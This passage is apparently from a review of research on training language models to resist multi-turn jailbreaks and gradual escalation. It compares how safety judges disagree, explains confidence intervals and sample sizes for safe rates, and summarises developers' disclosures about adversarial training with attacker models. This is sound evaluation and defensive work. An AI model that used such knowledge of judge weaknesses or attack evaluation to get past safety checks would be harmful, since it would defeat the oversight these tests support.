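The judges differ much more on individual test sets. StrongREJECT rated 42.4% of untrained Llama's replies to CoSafe as safe, while Llama Guard 3 rated 97.4% as safe. This 55-point gap is larger than almost any effect of training in the study. On Llama's AdvBench conversations, X-Boundary had the second-highest safe rate of any method under GPT-5 mini (97.9%) but the lowest under Qwen3Guard (36.8%). One possible explanation is that disrupting a model's internal representations can produce broken text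 instead of a refusal, and judges may treat such text differently, but confirming this would require reading the replies.

The AdvBench figures for untrained Llama in the five additional tables look wrong. Every judge in those tables rates it as safer than Llama trained with DPO, MTSA or MUSE-D, while GPT-5 mini rates it as less safe. The untrained model also beats SDGO by 7 to 23 points, although SDGO barely changed the model on most of the other sets. These figures may come from different conversations, so they are a poor baseline.

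Ma and colleagues measured agreement on single conversations by comparing verdicts on 3,738 of them using the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no labels. Phi is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is more informative than the share of matching verdicts. If two judges each picked 5% of conversations at random to call harmful, they would agree about 90% of the time, but phi would be 0.

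Every pair of judges agreed more often than chance, but only moderately. The trained model's written decision agreed with the judges about as well as they agreed with each other. Ma and colleagues take this as support for using the decision as a reward. The result does suggest that the decision tracks real harm, though moderate agreement among judges is not a high standard.

In practice, developers can use at least two judges of different kinds and have people read a sample of the conversations on which the judges disagree. People should also read some on which the judges agree, because both judges can miss the same problems.

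### What a small difference can mean

A safe rate from a few hundred conversations is an estimate. Ma and colleagues give each one a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For a safe rate $p$ measured on $n$ conversations, the interval extends on either side by roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

On MHJ, the label-checked method scores 75.2% ($n=537$), plus or minus about 3.6 points. MTSA scores 70.9% on the same set, plus or minus 3.8. These intervals overlap, so the results don't show which method handles human-written attacks better on Qwen. On Llama, the scores are even closer, at 58.5% for the label-checked method and 55.1% for fine-tuning. The label-checked method also scores higher there under all five additional judges, but by only 2 to 7 points.

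A developer can learn more from the same data by comparing two models' results on each conversation, not just their totals. Suppose the first model fails on 100 of 500 conversations and the second fails on 80 of the same 500. If the second model's failures are all among the first model's 100, it did better on 20 conversations and worse on none, which would hardly ever happen by chance. If the two models failed on entirely different conversations, chance could easily explain the difference in totals.

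These intervals leave out some of the uncertainty. The 516 AdvBench conversations come from only about 100 goals, each attacked in five ways. A model that handles one goal badly may fail all five times, so the set holds less information than 516 unrelated conversations would. Ma and colleagues allow for this in the interval for the overall mean but not in the one for AdvBench alone. The intervals also don't cover differences between training runs, which can be large, as Agarwal and colleagues showed with repeated runs.

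*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) includes an extremely small test of gradual escalation, with only five conversations. Its method trains on single prompts and applies a fixed penalty when the average harm score in a batch exceeds a threshold. On 200 single-turn jailbreak prompts, the resulting model failed 17 times, compared with 86 for a model trained with an earlier method, Safe RLHF. In the five conversations that gradually steered towards harmful content, the new model failed in two and the old one in three. Pandit and colleagues describe this difference of one conversation as a "consistent edge".

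Five conversations are too few to support that. With two failures in five, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 12% to 77%, and with three failures it is 23% to 88%. If both models had a true failure rate of 50%, the new one would still have fewer failures in 38% of such tests by chance. The result is compatible with a large improvement, no improvement, or a decline. But it gives reason to doubt that the single-turn gain carries over in full, since two failures in five would be surprising for a model with a true failure rate of 8.5%.

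To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 60% to 40%, a developer needs about 95 conversations per model. For a drop from 25% to 20%, the developer needs about 1,100. MHJ is therefore too small to reliably distinguish methods that differ by five percentage points, unless the developer compares them conversation by conversation.

### What developers disclose

The companies behind the leading models now report multi-turn tests regularly, but they publish much less about how they train for them.

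OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", and credits "new robustness safety training techniques", which it doesn't describe. The system card adds that OpenAI trains against attacker models and that the improvement extended to multi-turn attackers kept out of training. This is good evidence that some form of adversarial training carries over to new conversational attacks, but it doesn't show whether the reward covered whole conversations, single replies or something else.

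One of the attackers OpenAI uses in training is GPT-Red, an internal model that searches for ways to break other models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had used earlier versions of it in training since GPT-5.3, but that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that take several exchanges. If so, it is poorly suited to training models against gradual escalation. The multi-turn attackers in the Astra tests came from other internal red-teaming work.

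Anthropic's 2026 system cards also include multi-turn tests, in which Claude Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5, even though it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Performance on single requests and on conversations can evidently change independently, which is a reason to test both. Claude Sonnet 5 was comparable overall to its predecessor, but Anthropic reports that it raised concerns earlier in the conversation about the aim of a request, an improvement that would not show up in the share of final replies that are safe.

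Anthropic introduced a set of multi-turn tests about elections for Claude Opus 5, and the model gave fewer failed and borderline responses on them than Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in its chat product's system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. The same model can therefore get different results through a chat product and through a developer interface, so a test report should state which system prompt was used.

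The companies disclose little about their training. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists the models' size, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Outside researchers therefore can't tell how much of the progress comes from training on conversations and how much from better data, better reasoning or clearer instructions.

### From 8 billion parameters to the largest models

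Ma and colleagues' results come from two models with about 8 billion parameters each, trained by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The leading models are far more capable, and their developers have already given them safety training.

The differences between Llama and Qwen are the best reason not to assume that these results hold for other models. The two models are similar in size, yet Ma and colleagues' two rewards ranked in opposite order on them, and X-Boundary's gain was 26 points on Llama but 18 on Qwen, even after retuning. Because the ranking of the rewards changed between two small models, we can't use it to predict their ranking on a much larger one.

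Gains may be smaller for the most capable models. A model that already resists most attacks has less to learn from another set of conversations, and under GRPO it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed. *SaFeR-Steer*'s advantage over single-turn training was also smaller at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion. Writing a decision first may also help less in models that already reason about a request before answering. But this is uncertain, because Qwen had its own reasoning switched on throughout and still gained 26 points from the prompt alone.

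Larger models may also learn more easily to recognise where a conversation is heading, because this requires understanding people's aims, which more capable models are likely to do better. In *RED QUEEN*'s tests, the largest of three models had the highest attack success rate before training and the lowest after it, although only on a familiar pattern of attack.

Failure rates are also harder to measure in safer models. If a model fails on 1% of human-written attacks, a set of 537 would produce about five failures, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 2.2%. With so few failures, developers could miss that one training method has half the failure rate of another. To test such models, they need adaptive attackers that keep searching for failures, because replaying a fixed set of attacks will mostly produce refusals.
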